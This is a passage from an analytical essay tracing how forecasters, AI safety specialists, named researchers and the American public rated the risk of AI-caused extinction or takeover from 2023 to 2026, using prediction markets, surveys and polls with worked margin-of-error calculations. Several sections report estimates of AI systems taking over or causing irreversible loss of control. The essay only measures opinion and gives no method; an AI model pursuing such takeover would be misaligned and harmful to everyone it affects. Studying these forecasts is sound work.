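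Multiplying the three answers gives a probability of near-extinction through AI of about 7% in autumn 2024 and 1.9% in August 2025. If the numbers reflect changes of mind, forecasters came to think both that AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe and that a catastrophe would probably leave many survivors. The second change began while attention was declining, so this question gives the best support on either platform for the idea that people reassessed the danger in 2024.

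The question's median on Metaculus is also unstable. It was 57% in December 2024, when 230 people had answered, and had fallen to 45% by the time 241 had. A 12-point shift with 11 new forecasters suggests that a few active people have a lot of influence.

### Questions about extinction

The most popular question on the subject is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers extinction from any cause and had about 1,800 forecasters in October 2025. The community prediction was about 1.4% in 2023, 2% in March 2024, 0.5% in July 2025 and 1% in October 2025. At such low percentages, a few forecasters or rounding could account for the doubling between July and October.

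The answers also contradict one another. In October 2025, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) stood at 2%, with 76 forecasters, twice the figure for extinction from all causes. Together, the two figures imply that humanity would have at least an even chance of avoiding extinction after AI reduced it to a few thousand people. Recovery is possible, but it is hard to believe that forecasters meant to rate it so likely.

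will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) shows how divided the crowd can be. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) In October 2024 the median on Metaculus was 1% and the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. The median was 7% in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025. Someone who looked only at the first two dates would conclude that alarm had risen sevenfold.

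Manifold's prices seem to have fallen after 2023 as well. *The AI Forecast*, written around spring 2023, reports that prediction markets gave a 25% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, though its text doesn't name the platform. In early 2025 the Manifold price for the same outcome was 12–13%. By June 2026 a market with 814 traders stood at 14%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. These may be different markets with different traders, so the apparent drop is weak evidence. Still, Metaculus shows the same pattern of a high figure in 2023 and no recovery by mid-2026.

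### When forecasters expected general AI

Forecasters may have lowered their estimates of catastrophe because they expected general AI later, and their forecasts did move later. In 2023, the Metaculus community's median date for "weakly general" AI was the beginning of 2027. In mid-2026, it was June 2028. For a more demanding definition of general AI, the median in mid-2026 was February 2033, with a 25% chance before late March 2029. I have no dated 2023 figure for that question. In early 2025, however, forecasters on the two platforms gave about a 50% chance or more of AGI before 2030, depending on the definition.

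Estimated risk therefore seems to have fallen as the expected arrival date moved later. This is odd given how quickly AI improved over those years, and the definitions may partly explain it. The weaker definition includes requirements such as passing a particular kind of Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. As a reader of *AI risk timelines* objected in January 2026, an AI system could meet such criteria without being dangerous. The date can also move later because nobody runs the test.

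Metaculus has a question that connects timing to danger. In October 2025, the forecasts in Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) were 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s and 16% if it arrives in 2040–2059. Suppose the chance of arrival before 2030 fell from 50% to 30%, and the missing 20 points moved to the 2030s. The overall risk would fall by:

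0.20 × (50% − 28%) = 4.4 percentage points

That is almost exactly how much the estimated probability of AI catastrophe fell between early 2025 and August 2025. The match is partly coincidental, because the questions use different outcomes and the later timing figure comes from 2026. But it shows that a modest delay could explain the whole decline.

The early 2025 answers to the same question were 50%, 29% and 12%. So respondents didn't come to think that AGI arriving at a given time would be safer, and they thought it slightly more dangerous if it arrived in the 2040s or 2050s. This is evidence against a reassessment of the danger itself, and it fits poorly with the falling forecasts of near-extinction. The mismatch may be entirely due to different people answering the two questions.

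### Nobody collects on extinction

A trader who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect the payout. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that betting against extinction is also unattractive, because the trader's mana is tied up for years and could earn more elsewhere. It suggests that these prices behave like opinion polls. A comment on *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", since richer traders have more influence.

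In early 2025, Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. Yudkowsky created a market on the same outcome before 2030, which was also at 13%, while another user's version was at 5%. Taken literally, the price in Yudkowsky's market and those for the later dates imply that if humanity survives to 2030, there is almost no chance of AI wiping it out in the next 120 years.

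Yudkowsky tried to fix the incentives by setting his market to be cancelled in 2027, before anyone knows the answer. Traders can still profit by buying YES and selling at a higher price before then, but this rewards them for predicting what other traders will believe. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has reason to buy YES if she expects frightening headlines, so the price may follow attention more closely than anyone's actual estimate of the risk does.

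The economist Bryan Caplan uses a better method, in which the optimist pays the pessimist in advance and gets back more if the world survives. He made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, and *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes his second, with Greg Colburn. If thousands of people made these bets, the terms would reveal a good deal about their estimates, but hardly anyone does.

Metaculus awards points instead of money, and some users have joked that the best strategy is to forecast the lowest possible risk, since nobody will be around to punish them if they are wrong. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* replied that a forecaster has only about a 1-in-10,000 chance of living to 2100, finding Metaculus still running and caring about the points. With odds that low, the points give forecasters little reason to cheat or to be careful. XPT avoided this problem with reciprocal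 scoring.

Bad incentives can make every forecast too low or too high, which is a good reason to distrust the level of these forecasts. But the incentives were much the same in January 2025 as in August 2025, so they don't explain the fall well.

### What could create or hide a trend

Old forecasts could hide a change in opinion or make it show up late in the median. Someone who gave AI a 40% share of the risk in 2023 and never returned to Metaculus still counts towards the median, although less than a recent forecaster. Part of the fall in 2025 could therefore come from people who became less worried in 2024 but took months to update their forecasts.

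The bigger problem is that the forecasters change, as respondents do in repeated surveys. Between January and August 2025, the number of people who had forecast AI's share of the risk on Metaculus grew from 380 to 415, and the median fell from 36.9% to 25%. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, a few dozen sceptical newcomers could have moved the median a long way. With equal weights, newcomers alone probably couldn't have caused the whole fall. Even if all 35 had answered 25% or less, the median could have reached 25% only if fewer than 20 of the original forecasters had answered between 25% and 37%, which is unlikely because 30%, 33% and 35% are popular answers.

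A single person can also influence the crowd's estimate. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* quotes one forecaster who thought his own comment had arguably changed the community's estimate on one of these questions by about 10%.

Small trades can do the same on Manifold. In the early days of the market on the extinction statement, bets worth about $3 caused visible spikes. Markets with fewer than 15 traders once gave a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people in a disaster before 2029, but a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000, which is inconsistent because the second outcome includes the first. Other traders usually reverse such errors, so they shouldn't produce a decline that lasts for a year. But only a few dated prices survive, and any of them could have been recorded during a spike.

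Metaculus records each person's successive forecasts. If it published the median for people who forecast in both 2023 and 2025, the series would have the advantages of a panel.

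## AI safety specialists and named forecasters

If attention fell because informed people reassessed the danger, some AI safety specialists should have lowered their estimates, since they know the arguments about catastrophe well. There is little sign that many did. But the only two surveys that can be compared, even roughly, date from 2021 and February 2026, so neither shows what specialists thought in 2024. The clearest change during the decline was that a few well-known forecasters came to expect very capable AI later, a shift they reversed in 2026.

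### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, the median in ESPAI's much broader sample in 2023.

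The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from events like a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Each person's estimate for AI can't be higher than their estimate for all causes, so the median for AI alone was at most 25% and may have been much lower.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be a bad future. The survey therefore doesn't show that a typical specialist puts the chance of human extinction at one in four.

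The same survey asked where the field should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Most respondents (43 of 59) wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average for AI systems taking over by themselves was −0.14, a slight preference for less work. Because the question was about changes from current spending, this may not mean that specialists had become less worried about losing control of AI. One reader pointed out that anyone who assumes a fixed budget has to score some area below zero. The preference for less work also came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032.

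### The comparison with 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Yudkowsky works at MIRI, and its staff are known for high estimates. The other recipients were mostly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres.

Both questions were about the likelihood that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. In another survey from about the same time, 75 specialists were asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI.

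| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of value from too little safety research | None | 20% | About 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of value from AI not doing what was intended | None | 30% | About 40% |
| Second survey, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| Second survey, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
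| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Specialists seem to have become more worried by 2026 compared with answers to Bensinger's first question, but less worried compared with answers to his second. Neither comparison is sound, because the summit asked a different question. Bensinger set no deadline, and a drastic loss of value could include a future in which humanity thrives but achieves only a small part of what it might have. Both differences would make his figures higher than the summit's. But the summit's question covered all causes, which would make its figures higher than his.

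The two 2021 surveys show how much such details matter. The second counted misuse of AI as well as accidents, so its estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, yet its median was a third to a half of his. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey, and those five gave a mean answer of 80% to his second question. Their answers can't fully explain the gap, since his median on that question was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who named no employer. Bensinger noted that the other survey offered respondents fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

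If two surveys of overlapping groups can differ by a factor of two or three within months, the comparison between 2021 and 2026 can't detect a change smaller than that. It is still evidence that specialists' estimates didn't collapse, provided that the people who stopped worrying were still among the respondents.

Specialists' estimates were high at the summit, even though attention had not yet returned. The estimates could still have been higher in 2023.

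### How the specialists were selected

Some readers of the summit results objected to calling the respondents leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by central figures in the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another reader listed several schools of thought that the group represented poorly, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented.

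The organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. But they thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent. This is a reasonable reply about the memos, which mostly concerned priorities rather than the probability of extinction, but the 25% is still representative only of the attendees.

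As with ESPAI, this kind of bias distorts the trend only if the bias changes over time. It might change, because people who decide that AI is unlikely to kill everyone have less reason to work on preventing that or to attend a summit about it.

Suppose 100 specialists work in AI safety in 2023, of whom 60 put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and 40 put it at 10%. The mean is 19%. By 2026, 20 of the less worried 40 have cut their estimates to 1% and left for other jobs, and nobody else has changed their mind. A survey of the 80 who remain would give a mean of 21%. The mean for the original 100 would be 17%, so the survey would show a rise even though the group's average estimate had fallen.

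New arrivals could distort the trend, raising the average estimate if the headlines of 2023 drew in unusually frightened people, or lowering it if they drew in people who mainly saw a growing field with good jobs. Finding out whether specialists reassessed the danger would require surveying the people who left the field.

### People with more than one estimate

Following named individuals avoids this problem, but famous people rarely answer the same question twice. The estimates below come from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The table leaves out Bengio and Amodei for lack of two dated figures from each about the same outcome.

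| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "The existential threat", no deadline | More than 50% | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Human extinction | 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | Semafor |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" | "Meaningful risk" | Semafor |
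| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% | Constantin |

I doubt that Hinton became less worried, although his estimates, taken literally, fell by at least four fifths while AI was improving enormously. If he did, he would be the most prominent person to have done so. His 2024 figure was what he said he "actually" thought, whereas in 2026 he was saying that someone else's figure was reasonable. In an undated remark that Bensinger and colleagues quote, he said that if he were advising governments he would put the chance at 10% over the next 20 years. Someone can privately think a catastrophe is more likely than not and still recommend a lower number because other well-informed people disagree.

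Those two ways of answering can give very different figures. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated a 37.5% risk from the arguments themselves, then reduced it to 3.38% to allow for possible biases and for factors the calculation had missed. A year later the same writer gave 17.42%, partly because several of the probabilities in the calculation had changed. An interviewer who was given 37.5% one year and 17.42% the next would have reported that the estimate fell by about half.

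Rewording can also create a false trend. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the same estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. If Amodei now gave extinction a 10% chance, he would seem much less worried than in 2025, but his view might not have changed, because the 25% may have included disasters that people survive.

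Christiano's case is clearer, even though his September statement has no number. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By November he saw about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year. Another specialist had forecast a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control in 2026. The two may simply disagree, so the twentyfold difference doesn't measure how much specialists' views changed.

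Christiano also gave a longer-term estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. If the risk were 10% in each year, it would reach only 27% after three:

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

To reach 50%, the risk would have to average about 25% a year in the second and third years. He therefore seems to expect most of the danger after the first year, unless the companies change course. The one-year figure may already allow for some chance that they will, which would make the later years somewhat less dangerous than this calculation suggests.

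Paul Christiano's worry about the coming year depends heavily on how fast AI develops. He saw a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, AI would within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires AI that powerful, this figure and his estimate of takeover risk together imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once such AI exists.

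Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon in September 2026, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". His estimate is more alarming than a direct comparison with the summit's 25% suggests, because it covers only extinction and only ten years. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about AI that might soon improve itself. Without an earlier figure from him, the estimate doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

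He may have felt freer to say it. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one participant recalled giving lower probabilities than usual when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. Kuran and Sunstein described this reputational pressure, which may have eased in September 2026.

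The evidence from 2021 is mixed on how much the fear of sounding strange lowered specialists' public estimates. Bensinger's confidential survey produced higher estimates than most specialists had given publicly, but three other anonymous surveys produced lower estimates than his. This fear should have affected all four surveys in the same way, so it probably doesn't explain why their results differed.

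Not everyone softened their language when attention was low. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues wrote that extinction was "the expected outcome" if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods. People who lower their estimates may attract less notice than people who raise them, since a researcher who moves from 15% to 8% is unlikely to make the news. The shortage of prominent examples of lowered estimates is therefore only weak evidence that few specialists became less worried.

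### When forecasters expected very capable AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published a better record of how its members' forecasts have changed, though it covers dates rather than the risk of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts below come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The years are medians for human-level AI or similar milestones, whose exact definitions vary. His colleague Eli Lifland has given a similar history of his own forecasts.

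| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Of the changes on record, these come closest to a reassessment by people who took the danger seriously. Metaculus forecasters lowered AI's share of catastrophic risk the same year.

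But this reassessment concerned speed, and it came too late to explain the decline in attention, which began in 2023. The changes were also small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195.

The dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

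The large change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

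The update's authors all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

These are not probabilities of catastrophe, but Lifland and colleagues did say that companies weren't on track to make such a system safe, and they called for a pause or a much slower pace.

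*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In the spring, Sentinel had listed its forecasters' medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. If the same five people answered a similar question in November and the group again took the middle answer, at least three of them must have moved to about 2028 or earlier. But this too is a forecast of when capable AI will arrive, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

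Other forecasters were more cautious. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he distinguishes the arrival of capable AI from a visible takeover, everyone's death and the point of no return, and says that passing that point in 2027 is possible but unlikely.

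Coxon's resignation came between the August and November forecasts, so the timing alone can't show whether the AI Futures Project was responding to evidence or to the mood. The project named the METR report as its largest single reason for the change. Mowshowitz objected that AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that forecasters should have believed them earlier. If he is right, the report may have influenced forecasters partly by making old information harder to ignore. But AI companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress, so an outside estimate gave forecasters a good reason to take those claims more seriously.

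## Public polls

The public's views should be especially likely to follow attention in the way Kuran and Sunstein described, because most people know little about AI extinction beyond what they hear from others. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The concerned share fell by ten percentage points by late 2024 and has since recovered almost completely. Concern fell and recovered much as attention did, but most of its recovery had happened by June 2025, a year before warnings of extinction became prominent again. A smaller series, which records whether people name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, shows no fall.

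### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

Few pollsters repeat the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, and Our World in Data says most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots. One exception is YouGov, which repeatedly asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

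YouGov (2023) first asked this question on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Even then, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. YouGov repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023) and in March 2024. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports the late 2024 figure, YouGov (2025) reports both 2025 figures, and YouGov (2026) reports the spring 2026 figure.

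| Survey dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | 13% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | 11% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% | 17% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% | – |
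| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | – |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | 18% |

The "not sure" figure for March 2024 is what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%.

### How much could be chance

YouGov draws its samples from a panel of volunteers, then counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population on things like age, education and past votes. In spring 2026 one person could count for as little as 0.05 of an average respondent or as much as 5. Unequal weights make a sample less precise than its size suggests. A common approximation divides the sample size by one plus the variance of the weights. Their standard deviation was 0.809, so the 1,099 respondents gave about as much precision as 664 equally weighted ones:

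1,099 ÷ (1 + 0.809²) = 664

The 95% margin of error for a share near 50% is then:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 664) = 3.8 percentage points

This is the margin that YouGov published. Without the weights it would have been 3.0 points.

The next table shows the other surveys with the same correction, assuming that about 1,100 people took part in March 2025. The margin for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. It is larger than the margin for a single survey because both figures are uncertain.

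| Change | Points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 | ±2.9 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | ±4.6 |
| April 2023 to late 2024 | −10 | ±3.7 |
| March 2025 to June 2025 | +6 | ±5.2 |
| Late 2024 to June 2025 | +7 | ±5.2 |
| Late 2024 to spring 2026 | +9 | ±5.2 |
| April 2023 to spring 2026 | −1 | ±3.9 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a ten-point fall. The rebound is less certain if it rests on March and June 2025 alone. YouGov rounds its figures, so the true change could have been from 37.4% to 42.6%, which is right at the margin. Late 2024 is also the lowest point in the series, and measuring a recovery from there tends to exaggerate it.

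Averaging several surveys avoids both problems. The three surveys from March 2024 to March 2025 average 37.3%, and the two since then average 44%. The difference is 6.7 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the recovery is very probably real too.

All these margins account only for random sampling error. If YouGov's volunteers differ from other Americans in ways the weighting doesn't correct for, every figure could be off by more than its margin, though as with ESPAI, this matters less for the trend.

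### Changes in the sample and the questionnaire

YouGov surveyed US adults in 2023 but describes its later samples as adult citizens. This can't explain the fall. Suppose noncitizens are a tenth of all adults, which is generous, and that 39% of citizens were concerned in April 2023, just as in March 2024. To bring the total to 46%, the percentage of noncitizens who were concerned would have to be:

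(46 − 0.9 × 39) ÷ 0.1 = 109

If noncitizens were 20 points more concerned than citizens, leaving them out would lower the total by only two points.

Changes in the questionnaire may matter more. In April 2023 the extinction question was the last of three. By spring 2026 it was the thirtieth of the questions YouGov published, and it came right after one about whether people trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions on deadly force. Respondents had already answered questions about job losses and conscious machines, and had rated ten possible harms picked at random from a list that included deepfakes and harmful weapons. The earlier questions could make people more worried, or could simply tire them.

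A larger share of people said they weren't sure in the two long surveys for which that figure is known (17% and 18%) than in the two 2023 polls (13% and 11%). Someone who moves from "somewhat concerned" to "not sure" lowers the headline figure without being reassured. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023, 47% in March 2024 and 54% in spring 2026.

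On this measure, nearly all the decline up to March 2024 had happened by November 2023. That timing fits the Google data better than it fits the later retreat in politics, since interest in existential risk in the Google data was falling well before the end of 2023. It also suggests that part of the four-point drop between November 2023 and March 2024 came from the change of questionnaire. The further drop to 36% and the rebound probably had other causes, unless YouGov changed its questionnaire again.

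### What moved with the fear of extinction

If public concern follows attention, it fell when expected but recovered too early. By June 2025 concern had returned to its November 2023 level, though Washington was paying about as little attention to extinction as at any time since 2023. *AI 2027* had drawn some coverage that April, but hardly enough to explain the recovery. Concern was two points higher in spring 2026 than in June 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. If that increase was real, it also came before the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation.

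A better explanation for the recovery is that Americans were turning against AI in general. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and answers to the two questions have moved closely together.

| Survey | Expect negative effects on society | Concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 42% | 39% |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
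| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| Spring 2026 | 46% | 45% |

The correlation is about 0.9, but with only five surveys it could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't show which opinion influences the other. People who start to fear extinction would presumably expect AI to be bad for society. But between March and June 2025, YouGov also found five-point rises in the shares of people very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity, deepfakes and less time spent face to face, which have little to do with extinction. A general dislike of AI explains all these increases, including the six-point rise on extinction.

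Unlike fear of extinction, workers' concern that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay barely changed. The share who were concerned was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. YouGov's respondents therefore didn't become calmer and then more anxious about everything, which makes it less likely that a change in the panel caused the swing in fear of extinction.

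People's expectations of AI's abilities don't explain the recovery either. In March 2024, 14% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it likely to become so. In spring 2026 the figures were 10% and 44%. Concern about extinction rose by six points over those two years and AI improved enormously, but the share of people who thought AI had surpassed them or would do so did not grow. LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact as the models improved, whereas the public seems to have become more worried for other reasons.

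Politics probably contributed to the rise in concern among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By about September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In between, a new US administration that was less interested in AI safety had taken office. This may explain why only liberals became more concerned better than new models or alarming headlines do, since both groups could see those.

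Liberals may have reasons beyond partisanship for seeing more danger. A liberal who thought in 2023 that the government would restrain AI companies, and who now thinks it won't, has a decent reason to be more worried. Similarly, a conservative who trusts the new government more than the old one might have become less worried, but conservatives' answers hardly changed. The national figure was nearly the same in spring 2026 (45%) as in 2023 (46%), but there may have been a large change among liberals that other people's answers partly offset.

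Nanji reported that in late 2024, 49% of respondents who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about the danger, compared with only 36% of all respondents. The group was small. If it was a tenth of the sample, as in March 2024, it had about 110 people and a margin of error of about 12 points. Some of them may also have overstated their knowledge. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if better-informed members of the public had led a reassessment.

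### General unease about AI

Polls by other organizations show that general unease about AI can stay level while fear of extinction changes. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when most people first heard of ChatGPT. Since then, Pew's figure has stayed within two points, while YouGov's fell by ten points and rose by nine.

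Gallup's series looks more like YouGov's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures alone would suggest that Americans warmed to AI and then cooled, while Pew's alone would suggest no change since 2023.

The difference may come from the answer options. Both Pew and Gallup offer a middle option, and slightly more than half of Gallup's respondents in 2026 said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. People who lean only slightly one way can move in and out of the middle without changing their minds much. Pew also asks about feelings, whereas Gallup asks about consequences, and a person could remain uneasy about AI while noticing that it hadn't yet done much damage.

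Pew and Gallup both found the clearest change among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and in Gallup's, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. Many of them are worried about work. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. A young person who fears there will be no entry-level jobs when she graduates can dislike AI without believing it could cause extinction.

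### Unprompted mentions

Naming AI in a question prompts people to worry about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, avoids this by asking Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The Observatory counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers, but the word "technology" alone isn't enough.

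Otto, writing for the Observatory, gives the results of four surveys. He dates the last one only as "today", but he writes in the same post that the Observatory, which began in 2021, is more than five years old, so that survey is from 2026. The margins of error below assume 300 equally weighted respondents per survey.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 |
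| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 |
| 2026 | 24% | ±4.8 |

This is an increase from about 21 people in 300 to about 72. The rise over the whole period is 17 points, with a margin of error of 5.6, so it is unlikely to be chance. The individual steps are less certain. The first, of five points, only just exceeds its margin of 4.7, and the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 is well within its margin of 5.5.

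That middle step matters most here because it covers the first part of the decline in attention. Over almost the same months, concern in YouGov's surveys fell by seven points. The Observatory's figures are compatible with a fall of two or three points in unprompted mentions or a rise of eight, but not with a collapse. They include nothing from the two years after April 2024, so they would not show it if mentions had dropped to 10% in early 2025 and then more than doubled.

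The samples come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Observatory accepted only adults living in the United States who were fluent in English, but these criteria don't make the samples representative of the country. People on such sites spend a lot of time at a computer and may have answered many other surveys about AI. If AI studies became more common on Prolific after 2022, its users would have thought of AI more readily each year, regardless of what was happening elsewhere.

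Otto calls the method rough. He says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers are contradictory, and he doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. But he thinks the series shows that awareness is "robustly rising", which seems right for the people on Prolific.

The limit of three answers creates another difficulty, since the share of people choosing AI depends partly on how likely the other causes of extinction seem. In an August 2025 poll where people picked up to three likely causes from a list, YouGov (2025) found that 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Many people in December 2022 had just lived through a pandemic. If their memories of it faded, some could have chosen AI instead of a pandemic in later polls without considering AI any more dangerous than before.

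Whether people think of AI when asked about extinction measures their attention to the risk, not how likely they think it is. By this measure, public attention was no lower in April 2024 than a year earlier, and it was somewhat higher by 2026. Extinction dropped off the agenda in Washington, but there is no sign of a similar decline in public attention.

### Belief and priority

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) takes its title from the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

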